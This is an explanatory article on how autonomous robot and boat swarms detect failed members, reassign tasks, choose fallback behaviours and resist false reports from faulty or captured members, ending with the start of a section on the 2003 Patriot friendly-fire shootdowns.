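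Two healthy robots that stop at the same time can flag each other as faulty. In a simulated swarm of 40 robots without any faults, each robot wrongly flagged between one and two neighbours per cycle, or 10% to 20% of them. When the robots avoided every neighbour they had flagged, the swarm split into groups heading in different directions. The researchers largely solved this by making each robot treat a flagged neighbour as faulty only half the time, at random. With eight of the 40 robots stuck, the others then aligned their headings almost as well as with perfect fault detection.

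The swarm sometimes moved better even with more false alarms. With stops of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds and drives of 2 to 3.5 seconds, each robot wrongly suspected about one neighbour per cycle, and alignment was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. With stops of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds and drives of 1.1 to 1.8 seconds, wrong suspicions rose to 1.8 per robot per cycle, but alignment improved to 0.86. Shefi and colleagues do not yet have a theory to explain this. They give no detection rate for the stuck robots, so the main evidence for the method is how well the swarm moved.

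### False alarms and missed faults

Even a low false-alarm rate per check can produce many false alarms across a group. Suppose a group checks each of its 30 boats once a minute for ten hours, and each check of a healthy boat has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a fault. That makes 30 × 600 = 18,000 checks and about 18 false alarms, or one every 33 minutes. If each boat also has a 10% chance of failing in that time, three boats fail on average. Even if the checks catch all three, only about three of the 21 alarms are real.

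If a single alarm sent a boat home, an average of 13.5 healthy boats out of 30 would leave during the ten hours. The harbour search needs 24 boats, so these false alarms alone would almost certainly make it fail.

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the limit that triggers an alarm, but the group then misses more faults. Suppose the check measures how far a boat has fallen behind its predicted position. For healthy boats, this distance follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 metres. A serious fault shifts the average to 40 metres, and a mild one to 20 metres.

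| Alarm limit | False alarms in ten hours | Chance that one check catches the serious fault | Chance that one check catches the mild fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3 m | 180 | 95% | 37% |
| 30.9 m | 18 | 82% | 14% |
| 37.2 m | 1.8 | 61% | 4% |

The group checks again every minute, so a strict limit mostly delays the detection of a lasting fault. At the middle limit, the group would take about seven minutes on average to catch the mild fault, and an intermittent fault may be gone by then.

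Requiring two alarms in a row works better than one strict limit if the errors at successive checks are independent. Requiring two in a row at the 23.3-metre limit would give about 1.8 false alarms in ten hours, the same as single alarms at the 37.2-metre limit. The two-alarm rule would catch the serious fault within two minutes 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the strict limit. But it would never catch a fault that lasts for only one check. It would also give false alarms in a steady current, which would push the same healthy boat past the limit at every check.

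How many false alarms a group can tolerate depends on what it does in response. Oğuz and colleagues' robots only change where they get their information, and Shefi and colleagues' robots still follow a suspect half the time. Both responses do little harm when an alarm is false and are easy to reverse, so they can work with false-alarm rates that would be far too high if each alarm sent a boat home.

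### When every member has the same error

Comparing members with one another does not reveal an error they all share, because the error cancels out. Suppose a fault in satellite navigation shifts every boat's position reading 200 metres to the east. When boat A subtracts boat B's reading from its own, the distance between them still looks correct, so no boat stands out even though the whole group is searching the wrong area.

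O'Keeffe's model begins to have this problem once most of the swarm is worn. When six or more of the ten robots wore down at the same time, false alarms increased because the worn robots' shared behaviour counted as normal and the remaining healthy robots could look faulty. In another test, O'Keeffe suddenly reduced the motors' condition by a third. When this affected most of the swarm, the model usually treated the change as normal. The fault library improved detection because it does not depend on what the other robots are doing, but the model still missed most of the degraded robots.

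Some of this tolerance is useful. Rough water can slow every boat when none is faulty, and raising 30 alarms would not help. But O'Keeffe warns that a group needs to recognise conditions that threaten all its members, and suggests combining comparisons between robots with a separate model of normal behaviour.

A group can detect a shared error by using an outside reference, a measurement that the error does not affect. For example, boat A could use radar to measure its distance from a buoy whose position is on the chart. If A's satellite position puts the buoy 900 metres away and the radar measures 1,100, something is wrong, even if the positions of all 30 boats are consistent. Self-diagnosis can also reveal a shared problem if each vehicle can estimate its own accuracy. According to Skymagic, drones in the Sydney show began landing when their position estimates became less accurate, whether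 or not they differed from their neighbours.

Checking the group's overall progress can detect failures in which no member looks faulty. When boats A and C keep giving way to each other, both send heartbeats, follow their programs and behave alike, so only the unsearched lane shows that something is wrong. An operator could compare the area searched each hour with the plan and raise an alarm when the group falls behind.

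This check is better at detecting a shared failure than a single broken boat. If the area that each of 30 boats covers in an hour varies independently with a standard deviation of 10%, the group's total has a standard deviation of 1.8%. Losing one boat reduces the total by 3.3%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. A bad software setting that slows every boat by 10% would show clearly in the total, but not when comparing the boats with one another.

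The progress figure must not depend on the same faulty readings. If the boats calculate the area they have searched from positions that are 200 metres off, the total will look right. One solution is to place a few dummy mines at known positions and check whether the boats report them there.

### From simulated robots to boats

O'Keeffe, Oğuz and colleagues, and Shefi and colleagues all tested their new methods in simulation. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* mentions earlier immune-inspired work on physical robots, but that work diagnosed faults after they had been detected and assumed robots could repair one another in the field. The US Office of Naval Research's international arm helped fund Oğuz and colleagues' study, which shows naval interest in the problem, but the researchers say the method still needs field experiments with real robots.

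Published accounts of the US Navy's 2025 tests describe people dealing with the idle and stalled boats but do not mention whether the boats could check one another for failures. A working check might have mattered in July, when one boat stalled and another ran over it.

Each method would need changes before it could work at sea. A boat travelling at 22 knots cannot stop for 0.6 seconds to look around, and waves would move its camera even if it could. Comparing power use is also harder, because a boat heading into the wind needs more power than an identical boat heading downwind. The group would have to compare boats on similar headings or include the wind in its model of normal behaviour.

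## How can a group carry on, or stop safely, after a failure?

After detecting a failed member, a group has to isolate it, restore any communication that passed through it, give its task to another member, and decide whether enough members are left to continue. The members do this with incomplete information about one another, so recovery can cause new failures. A group that cannot continue needs a way to stop that is safe for its members and the people around them.

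### Isolating the failed member

The other members first have to stop relying on what the failed one transmits. Healthy e-puck robots stayed beside broken ones because they kept responding to the broken robots' signals. But if boats A and C delete a failed boat B from their records, their collision avoidance may also lose track of it, even though it is still an obstacle as it drifts. It is safer for A and C to ignore B's messages but keep its last known position, and to avoid a circle around that point that grows as B drifts.

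In a confined space, a failed member can block the others even if they ignore its signals. Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, tested robots that push a stalled one aside. The robots, each 32 centimetres long, fetched magnetic pellets from the end of a three-metre tunnel wide enough for two of them. They did not communicate, and none knew in advance that another had stalled. Each robot kept a running score of its collisions with robots and with walls along the tunnel, and old collisions gradually counted for less. It then estimated the probability that a robot it had hit was a stalled one:

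R = eʳ / (eʳ + eʷ)

Here r is the score for collisions with robots around that point, and w is the score for collisions with walls. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a robot score 2 higher than the wall score gives 0.88. A robot heading home pushed with probability R, and its pushing moved the stalled robot towards the exit. Robots heading in did not deliberately push, because that would have driven the stalled robot deeper. A robot that made no progress within a set time stopped pushing.

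The researchers placed a switched-off robot across the middle of the tunnel and let three others work for 30 minutes. They ran three trials with deliberate pushing and three without. Both methods did about equally well for the first ten minutes, but by the end the pushing robots had delivered nearly twice as many pellets. In two of their three trials, the pushing robots had moved the switched-off robot to where it blocked the tunnel less. In one trial without deliberate pushing, accidental bumps drove it deeper into the tunnel.

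Each method had only three trials, so even if every trial with pushing beat every trial without it, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The published statistical test compares trials within each method, so it does not measure the difference between the methods. Aina and colleagues say that pushing does not work when the stalled robot is in a dead end, and that crowding makes the method harder to use with more robots. Their robots could tolerate collisions, whereas pushing a drone boat that carries a warhead would be dangerous. The nearest equivalent at sea is a tow, which took crews all night after the Navy's boats idled in May 2025.

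### Restoring communication

If B was relaying messages between A and C, losing it can cut them off from each other even though both still work. Backup routes like those of Oğuz and colleagues can then carry the messages. To choose a route, each robot estimates the total weight of the links between it and the leader, where congestion increases a link's weight. It adds each neighbour's estimate to the weight of the link to that neighbour, then adopts the lowest total. Suppose one neighbour has an estimate of 2 and a congested link with a weight of 2, and another has an estimate of 3 and a clear link with a weight of 0.5. The totals are 4 and 3.5, so the robot uses the clear link even though that neighbour is further from the leader. The estimates adjust as the robots move.

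A backup route only works if another member is within radio range. Otherwise, the robots have to move. *Target assignment for robots constrained by limited communication range* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which scattered robots travel towards a meeting point until messages can pass between every pair, directly or through others. They then choose a leader, which assigns all the tasks. Two groups of boats 10 kilometres apart with a radio range of 4 kilometres would each have to travel 3 kilometres, which takes about 4.4 minutes at 22 knots, and the same again to return. They would also need to agree on the meeting point before losing contact.

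### Reassigning the task by auction

Once the remaining boats can communicate, one of them has to take over B's task. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which vehicles auction tasks among themselves without an auctioneer. Each vehicle builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, and bids on each task according to how much it would add to the vehicle's total score. The vehicles then exchange bids with their neighbours, and any vehicle that has lost a task revises its bundle. They repeat the bidding and the exchange until the assignments stop changing.

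Suppose three boats have to search three areas. The table gives the minutes each boat needs to reach each area:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Boat B | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Boat C | 45 | 30 | 15 |

Searching an area takes 40 minutes. Travelling between areas 1 and 3 takes 30 minutes, and travelling from area 2 to either of them takes 15. An area is worth 100 points minus one for each minute before its search starts, but never less than zero.

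A can start area 1 after 10 minutes, so it bids 90. It could then start area 2 after 10 + 40 + 15 = 65 minutes, so it bids 35. B makes the same choices, bidding 85 for area 1 and 30 for area 2. C bids 85 for area 3 and 30 for area 2. No boat bids on a third area, because none could start one in time to score points.

When the boats compare bids, B learns that A has outbid it for area 1. B must also withdraw its bid for area 2, because it calculated that bid assuming it would search area 1 first. B can now start with area 2, so it bids 80 and beats A's 35. After another exchange, A has area 1, B has area 2 and C has area 3. The total score is 255, the highest possible in this example. In general, the algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible total, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026).

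If B sinks just after it reaches area 2, its bid of 80 stays on the other boats' lists, and neither boat can beat it. Area 2 stays assigned to the sunken boat until A and C delete the bid. A then wins the area with its old bid of 35 and starts there after 65 minutes, 45 minutes later than B did. The auction therefore depends on the group detecting the failure correctly.

*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls the algorithm a cornerstone of its field but says it has difficulty when tasks appear or change during a mission. Every failure creates such a change. Later versions address some of the practical problems. One sends messages only when something relevant happens, which reportedly cuts communication by 52% without worsening the assignments.

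### When the network splits

The same procedure goes wrong if B has not sunk. Suppose all three boats have started searching when A loses radio contact with the other two. A's software counts B and C as lost and deletes their bids, while B and C delete A's. A then plans to search area 2 after area 1, and B plans to search area 1 after area 2. A finishes area 1 after 50 minutes and B finishes area 2 after 60, so they pass each other on the way to their next areas. If they don't regain contact, each wastes 40 minutes searching an area the other has already searched.

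In a search, this mistake wastes time and fuel. If the task were to attack a target, both boats would attack it. Lost messages can also leave a task unassigned.

A boat may be able to tell when it arrives that another boat has already done its task. In *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026), robots without a communication link cannot observe each other's choices and learn that a task is finished only by reaching it. They waste the trip but do not repeat the work. This would help with a destroyed target, but a boat cannot tell by looking whether an area of water has already been searched.

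All the remedies for a split network have a drawback, usually delay. The simplest is to wait before counting a member as lost. If radio outages last two minutes on average and end at random, about 8% last longer than five minutes and 0.7% longer than ten. Waiting ten minutes would therefore prevent nearly all false reassignments, but after a real loss, the lost member's area would go unsearched for ten minutes longer.

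Another remedy, common in computer networks, is to let part of a group reassign tasks only if it has more than half of the original members. A could not take over area 2, but B and C could still take over area 1 while A was searching it. To prevent this, A's claim to area 1 would have to expire after, say, ten minutes without contact, and B and C would have to wait slightly longer before taking over. This would avoid overlap, but A would have to abandon useful work. The rule also fails if the group splits evenly, because 15 boats out of 30 are not a majority. If 16 boats sank, the surviving 14 could never reassign any tasks.

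A group can also accept duplication and end it when contact returns. *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype* (2026) gives the task to whichever robot has the higher score for it. To avoid switching too often, its robots accept a new leader only after the election has produced the same result for a set number of rounds, and they transfer a task only if this improves the score by a set percentage. If a round took one second and the robots required ten matching results, every change of leader would take at least ten seconds.

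Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how much message loss disrupts such methods. In one test, four stationary simulated robots exchanged messages for up to 500 rounds to divide ten targets. A plan was complete if it assigned every target exactly once, and stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. With perfect communication, a version of the bundle algorithm for unsynchronised robots produced a complete plan in all 100 trials and a stable one in 98. When each message had a 50% chance of being lost, those numbers fell to 35 and nine.

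Two of the other methods produced stable plans in all 100 trials even at that loss rate. In one of them, each robot calculates the whole team's assignment from the same positions and targets, so it needs no messages about who takes which task. The robots agreed only because they started with the same data, and after a failure they may not have it. If one robot counts a teammate as lost and another does not, the same calculation would give them different plans. In a separate test, where the robots moved and relied on status messages that could get lost, robots using this method made an average of 1.7 duplicate visits per mission across all the degraded conditions.

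Calculating a plan can also cause delay. With perfect communication, the bundle algorithm took a median of 310 seconds on a laptop to settle a complete plan for 50 targets, compared with 0.15 seconds for the method in which each robot calculates the whole assignment. When the robots planned only two targets ahead and revised their plans as they moved, the bundle algorithm needed about 0.26 seconds of computing for an entire mission. A group that has to recover quickly should therefore avoid planning too far ahead.

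### Replacing a lost leader

Auctions let a group work without a leader, but a group with a leader needs a way to replace it. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes a hierarchy that robots build and repair themselves. Each robot starts as the leader of a group of one. When two groups meet, their leaders compare a measure of quality, such as the number of robots each leads, and the leader with the lower value joins the other group. If the values are equal, the choice is random. Each robot communicates only with those directly above and below it in the hierarchy, passing sensor information up and instructions down. If the leader fails, the nearest robot takes over and keeps the same formation and goals.

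This gives two separated groups a rule for choosing a single leader when they meet again, but they can still do the same work while apart because the replacement leader continues with the old goals.

The researchers tested the design with small ground robots and quadcopters. They shut down individual robots remotely, including leaders, and the rest reorganised. In five trials with several permanent failures and no replacements, the group could lose ground robots and stay connected. But losing a quadcopter left some ground robots out of contact with the group, because in these experiments they had no sensors of their own and depended on the quadcopters' cameras.

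In simulations with 65 robots, each robot had either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of failing, and the leader could fail too. In all 100 trials, the group reorganised and continued with every robot that still worked and was not stuck. After losing all communication for up to 30 seconds, the group re-formed every time and left behind no more than three robots. Groups of up to 125 robots always assembled within the time limit, but groups of 220 to 250 failed to do so in about 20% of trials.

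These results are strong for robots that shut down, which was the less harmful kind of failure in the e-puck experiments. Zhu and colleagues do not report a test in which a leader kept giving orders after its decision-making or sensors had failed. In that case, the group would have to detect the fault and remove the leader before the replacement rule could help.

### Deciding whether to continue

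A group can reassign every task and still have too few members to finish. The harbour search needs 24 of its 30 boats to work to the end, and each boat has a 0.9 probability of doing so. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, a boat still working at the halfway point has a probability of √0.9, or about 0.95, of working to the end. If 27 boats are still working then, the search has a 95% chance of success. The chance falls to 63% with 25 boats and 28% with 24. A commander can choose the lowest acceptable chance of success before launch, and the software can calculate the minimum number of boats needed at each stage.

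This rule can fail if the network splits. If a split divides 30 working boats into two groups of 15, each group counts the other 15 boats as lost, treats the search as impossible, and goes home, although together they could have finished it. Waiting before counting a boat as lost would help here too, but the boats would use fuel while they waited.

### Choosing a fallback behaviour

A vehicle that loses contact, or belongs to a group that has given up, needs a fallback behaviour. The best choice depends on the vehicle and its surroundings:

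| Fallback | Boat in traffic | Aircraft | Armed ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Floats, but drifts into the path of others | Works only if it can hover, and only while its battery lasts | Stops moving, but may still be able to fire |
| Circle | Stays in the area and can still steer, but may cross the traffic repeatedly | Suits aircraft that cannot hover, but uses fuel and needs clear airspace | Keeps a weapon moving among people for little benefit |
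| Return | Needs a reliable position and a clear route | Has the same needs, and may approach friendly air defences without contact | May approach friendly troops who cannot tell what it is doing |
| Self-disable | Becomes a drifting hulk that needs a tow | Comes down wherever it is | Cannot fire, but an enemy may capture it |

An armed vehicle needs two fallbacks, one for movement and one for its weapon. Locking the weapon whenever the vehicle loses contact prevents an unsupervised shot, but it lets an enemy disarm the vehicle by jamming its radio. Having the vehicle disable itself is hardest to justify when false alarms are common, because it may be unable to restart when contact returns.

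A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can be unsafe for a group. Suppose ten boats form a chain that relays messages from shore, and each has orders to return if it loses contact. If the link between the second and third boats fails, the eight boats beyond it all lose contact with the shore and turn back, although only one link is broken. If the other boats waited in place, the third could move closer to the second and repair the chain.

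Returning can also bring many vehicles to the same place at once. Thirty boats that lose contact in the same minute may all head for one harbour entrance, unable to coordinate because their radios have failed. Designers can assign each boat a different departure time in advance, which works without a radio as long as the boats' clocks agree. With one-minute intervals, the last boat would wait 29 minutes, possibly in traffic. Aircraft can circle at different heights to stay apart.

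If every boat idles after a failure, a convoy may lose its whole protective screen at once, or the boats may obstruct a channel. A human stop command carries the same risk if it triggers the same fallback in every boat. Designers therefore have to choose fallbacks for the group as a whole and may need to give different boats different ones.

### Run-time assurance

A fallback can also take effect before anything has visibly failed. In run-time assurance, a complex controller, perhaps one that learned from data, normally steers the vehicle, while a monitor checks whether the vehicle is approaching a limit, such as a minimum distance from a breakwater. If it gets too close to the limit, the monitor switches control to a much simpler controller that engineers have been able to verify. The US Air Force's F-16s have a related system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground,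 though it overrides a pilot rather than another program.

The monitor has to act early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose a boat is heading for a breakwater at 22 knots, or 11.3 metres per second, and the simple controller can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The boat needs 11.3² / 2 = 64 metres to stop. If switching takes one second, the boat covers another 11 metres, and the estimate of its position may be off by 10 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch controllers at least 85 metres from the breakwater. A larger margin would be safer but would interrupt the complex controller more often.

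With this design, engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, and only for the limits they have chosen. They don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right. The boat can still hit the breakwater if the proof's assumptions are wrong, for example if the engine cannot brake the boat as hard as expected, or if the monitor uses the same faulty position as the complex controller. A monitor with its own sensor, such as a radar, would protect against a bad position reading.

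Boats that have each been verified separately can still collide with each other. If two of these boats head straight towards each other and each monitor treats the other boat as a fixed obstacle, both monitors take over when the boats are 85 metres apart. Each boat then needs 75 metres to switch controllers and stop, 150 metres in total, so they collide. Allowing for both boats' position errors, the monitors would have to act at about 170 metres. This works only if both boats brake, so the simple controller may also need to turn the boat away.

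Run-time assurance also cannot end a deadlock like the one among the three crossing boats, because it does not decide which boat goes first. A monitor could enforce group-wide limits, such as how many boats may idle in a channel, but it would need information from the other boats. If the radio link has failed, that information may be missing when the boats choose their fallbacks.

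## What if a member sends false information?

The recovery methods described so far mostly assume that messages are true. A boat can send false ones while its engine, radio and heartbeat all work. An enemy may have captured it and changed its software, someone may be feeding its sensors false signals, or a fault such as a bad compass may be corrupting its reports. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it behaves differently from how its designers intended, whether through malice or a defect, and honest if it follows its program.

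Digital signatures can stop an outsider from sending messages in boat B's name. They do not help if the enemy holds B and its keys, or if B signs a wrong position from its own faulty sensor.

An attacker can do more harm than a random fault. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) notes that a single random fault among n members hits any particular one with probability 1/n. If one boat in a group of 30 connects the two halves, a random fault has a one-in-30 chance of hitting it, but an attacker who has studied the network will choose it. A faulty boat also sends the same wrong value to everyone, whereas an attacker using separate links can send different values to different boats. Broadcast radio makes this harder because every boat in range receives the same message.

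### How one boat can steer an average

Suppose boats A, B and C agree on a heading by each averaging all three headings once a second. A and C start at 90 degrees, but an enemy controls B, which always reports 180. After one second A and C are at 120 degrees, then 140, then about 153. The gap between their heading and B's reported heading shrinks by a third each second, and after ten seconds it is less than 2 degrees. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that a single member can bring all the others to any value by holding its own constant.

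Adding more honest boats slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If 29 honest boats and one false reporter all exchange headings, the gap shrinks by half in about 21 seconds and by 99% in a little over two minutes.

### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues propose a rule that limits this influence. Designers first choose F, the largest number of false reporters they expect among any boat's neighbours. In each round, a boat then does the following:

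1. It sorts the values its neighbours have sent.
2. It discards the F highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It does the same with the F lowest of those below its own value.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

The average can weight values differently, but the simplest version weights them equally. A boat always keeps its own value, which earlier versions of the rule could discard.

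Suppose five boats exchange estimates of how far east of a buoy a mine lies, and F is 1. Boats A to D estimate 100, 104, 98 and 102 metres, and E falsely reports 400.

| Boat | Own estimate | Discards above | Discards below | Averages | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400 | 98 | 100, 102, 104 | 102 |
| B | 104 | 400 | 98 | 100, 102, 104 | 102 |
| C | 98 | 400 | none | 98, 100, 102, 104 | 101 |
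| D | 102 | 400 | 98 | 100, 102, 104 | 102 |

A plain average would be 160.8 metres, well outside the range of the honest estimates. With the rule, if E keeps reporting 400 metres, C gradually joins the others at 102 metres. That is 1 metre from the average of the four honest estimates, because the rule also discards some honest values.

If no honest boat has more than F false neighbours, the honest values always stay within their starting range. E can still influence the result within that range, for example by reporting 103. This hardly matters when the honest estimates are 6 metres apart, but it could matter a great deal if the boats started with headings 90 degrees apart.

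The protection fails if more than F boats send false values. If D also reported 400, A would discard only one of the two false values and average 100, 104 and 400, which gives about 201. Setting F to 4 would exclude any number of false reporters in this group, but each boat would then discard all its neighbours' values, so the boats would never agree. Designers therefore have to guess how many boats an enemy might control. This is especially hard when boats share software, because one intrusion could affect all of them.

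The rule also discards true reports that only one boat can make. Suppose the mine drifts to 180 metres, and only C passes close enough to detect this. The others discard C's 180 just as they discarded E's 400. The rule therefore suits quantities that every member can measure, such as a shared heading. For an unusual sighting, sending a second boat to check would be better.

### Which networks can still agree

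Because boats discard information, they may never agree, even when every boat is honest. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, by Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), gives an example. Suppose 30 boats form two halves of 15, and each boat has a link to every other boat in its half and to one boat in the other half. The network has 225 links, and an enemy would have to remove 15 boats to split it. But if one half is heading 90 degrees and the other 100, and F is 1, each boat discards the only value it receives from the other half. Both halves then keep their headings forever, whereas plain averaging would have brought them to a common heading.

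The network needs a property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of boats that do not overlap, at least one group contains a boat with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The rule is certain to bring the honest boats to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest boat has more than F false neighbours.

When F is 1, this means three outside neighbours. Suppose all three report lower headings than the boat's own. At most one of these reports is false, and the rule discards at most one low value, so at least one honest value remains and shifts the boat's heading towards the other group's. In the two-halves network, no boat has more than one neighbour in the other half, so the network is only 1-robust.

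The placement of links matters more than their number. A designer could start with five boats all linked to one another, then add the other 25 one at a time, linking each to three boats already in the network. This produces a 3-robust network with only 85 links. Protection against three false reporters per neighbourhood requires a 7-robust network, which the same method can build with 197 links. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) studies networks that achieve the greatest possible robustness with the fewest links.

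A group at sea may not be able to keep even the 85 links. Each boat needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours, so the guarantee fails if jamming cuts one link to a boat that has only three. If one of the two remaining neighbours then reports a value higher than the boat's own and the other reports a lower one, the boat discards both and stops adjusting. Boats that stay silent to avoid detection cannot use the rule. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that relaying values through other members reduces the number of direct links a network needs, though values may then arrive at different times.

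It is also hard to check whether a network is robust. Thirty boats can form about 100 trillion pairs of separate groups, and Zhang and colleagues proved that no known method can check every large network quickly. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) adds that the links between moving robots can change, so one check may not be enough. However, Zhang and colleagues found that large networks with random links become robust at about the same density of links as they become connected. Their two-halves network is an extreme case, but two flotillas with only a few radio links between them could have the same problem.

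### Making false reports expensive

Another approach makes members pay to report. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested this with up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage of white tiles, which was 25%. They could communicate only within about 10 centimetres. They kept their reports and accounts on a blockchain, a shared record that each robot stores and no single robot can rewrite.

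Each report cost 40 tokens. Once the record held as many new reports as there were robots, a program discarded those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots with accepted reports got their tokens back and shared the tokens spent on rejected ones. If the program rejected three out of 16 reports, for example, each of the other 13 robots gained about nine tokens. Every robot also received 20 tokens at intervals that kept doubling, so a robot whose reports were always rejected could afford only about four reports in the first half hour.

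In the main test, up to nine of the 24 robots (37.5%) always reported 0% white tiles. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, both with real robots and in simulation. A plain average of 15 accurate reports and nine zeros would be 15.6%, an error of 9.4 points. The swarm took longer to agree when more robots sent false reports, because it had fewer valid reports to use. The evidence from real robots is fairly good for such a simple task, though each setting had only five runs.

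The method may have been close to failing. Strobel and colleagues write that the program rejected reports more than 20 percentage points from the current estimate, but a later paper from the same laboratory gives the limit as 10. The lower figure fits the results better, because nine zeros would lower the first average to about 15.6%, and a 20-point limit would then have accepted the zeros. With a 10-point limit, ten false reporters would have lowered the first average to 14.6%, and the program would have rejected even perfectly accurate reports.

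Honest robots could also lose out. In one simulation, two reported before they had taken enough readings, lost their tokens and earned much less than the other honest robots. The method is slow too. The robots waited at least 15 seconds between additions to the shared record, and a boat at 22 knots covers 170 metres in that time. Strobel and colleagues suggest handling urgent data locally. They warn that the record is no longer trustworthy if an attacker controls more than half of the robots, and that an attacker could exploit a split network to gain a majority in one part.

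### False reporters that adapt

A robot that always reports zero is easy to defend against. The later paper, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues' *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), simulated robots that reported 9 points below the swarm's average, just inside the limit. The program accepted their reports, which gradually pulled the estimate down. The method also failed when half of the starting swarm reported zero, even though every robot that joined later was honest.

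Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot uses a private test to list suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots must contribute valid reports before they can vote. In one simulation, 12 honest robots faced a stream of false newcomers, with two more joining each time the swarm expelled a robot. When newcomers could vote after one valid report, the false robots took over completely in some runs. When newcomers needed ten, the false robots' share of the swarm rose as high as 80% but later fell below a third. That recovery came in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding false robots, so it does not show that the swarm could withstand a continuing intrusion.

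The vote also expelled honest robots. The white tiles were in two corners, so a robot's reports depended partly on where it had been, and accurate but unusual readings could look false. The researchers repeated the takeover test with eight real robots, once for each of four settings, and the swarm's size changed roughly as it had in simulation.

A robot can get past probation and reward systems by behaving well until it has gained influence. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) tested robots that earned tokens by sending good data and could later spend them on manipulating the result. When there were three or more of these robots, they consistently earned more tokens than the honest ones.

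An attacker can also outnumber honest members by inventing identities, which is called a Sybil attack. In a hardware test in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), five honest robots tried to agree on a heading while three malicious robots posed as nine. Without protection, the honest robots all adopted the malicious heading and crashed. With an earlier trust-based method, they also ended near that heading because they trusted the false messages at first. With the new method, they calculated how far to trust each identity, excluded all the false ones and agreed on a heading within the range of their starting headings.

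Discarding extreme values could not have guaranteed this result, because each honest robot had at most four honest neighbours and nine false ones. F would have had to be 9, and the robot could have discarded every honest value along with the false ones. The test is encouraging because it used real robots and false members outnumbered honest ones, but it was small. No comparable test with boats at sea appears to have been published.

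Members that send false information can also support one another's reports. For example, captured boat B might falsely report a smooth track along its assigned lane, and captured boat C might confirm it. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026), which studies groups of rovers, says that existing methods for locating several robots together do not deal with members that can produce coherent false tracks.

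### A false signal that every boat receives

An enemy can mislead a whole group without capturing any boat by spoofing satellite navigation. Spoofing replaces the real signals with counterfeit ones that make a receiver calculate the wrong position, whereas jamming drowns the real signals out. If the same counterfeit signal shifts every boat's position by the same amount, uncompromised boats will send false reports that agree with one another.

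The filtering rule can then discard the only correct report. Suppose spoofing makes boats A to D place the mine at 300, 304, 298 and 302 metres, about 200 metres too far east. Boat E navigates by radar and correctly reports 100. With F at 1, the other four boats discard E's value. E discards only the 304 and averages 100, 298, 300 and 302, so its estimate rises to 250 in one round. Paying for reports would not help either, because E would lose its tokens and the others would share them.

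A spoofer can also avoid a sudden jump by moving the false position gradually. Moving it by half a metre a second would put the whole group 200 metres off in less than seven minutes.

An outside reference, such as a radar distance to a charted buoy, could still reveal the error. But if one boat could overrule the rest by claiming such a measurement, a captured boat could falsely claim one. Each boat can instead take its own measurement, but this requires a charted object within range, and using radar can reveal the boat's position to the enemy.

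## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries mistook the aircraft for enemy missiles because their own equipment gave them false information. Soldiers crew every Patriot battery and a battalion command post coordinates them, so they are not an autonomous group. The cases are still relevant because several units shared information about what was in the sky, software handled much of the decision about what to fire at, and official inquiries published some of their findings.

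### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit at radar displays. The battalion command post collects information from several batteries and gives them orders. An officer there, the tactical director, runs the air battle.

Patriot's software keeps a track, or record, of each detected object and compares the object's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent with stored criteria for different kinds of missile. The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. If the object moves like a missile and does not answer, the display shows a missile symbol. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can meet both conditions.

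What Patriot does next depends on its mode. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the crew authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it (human on the loop). The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

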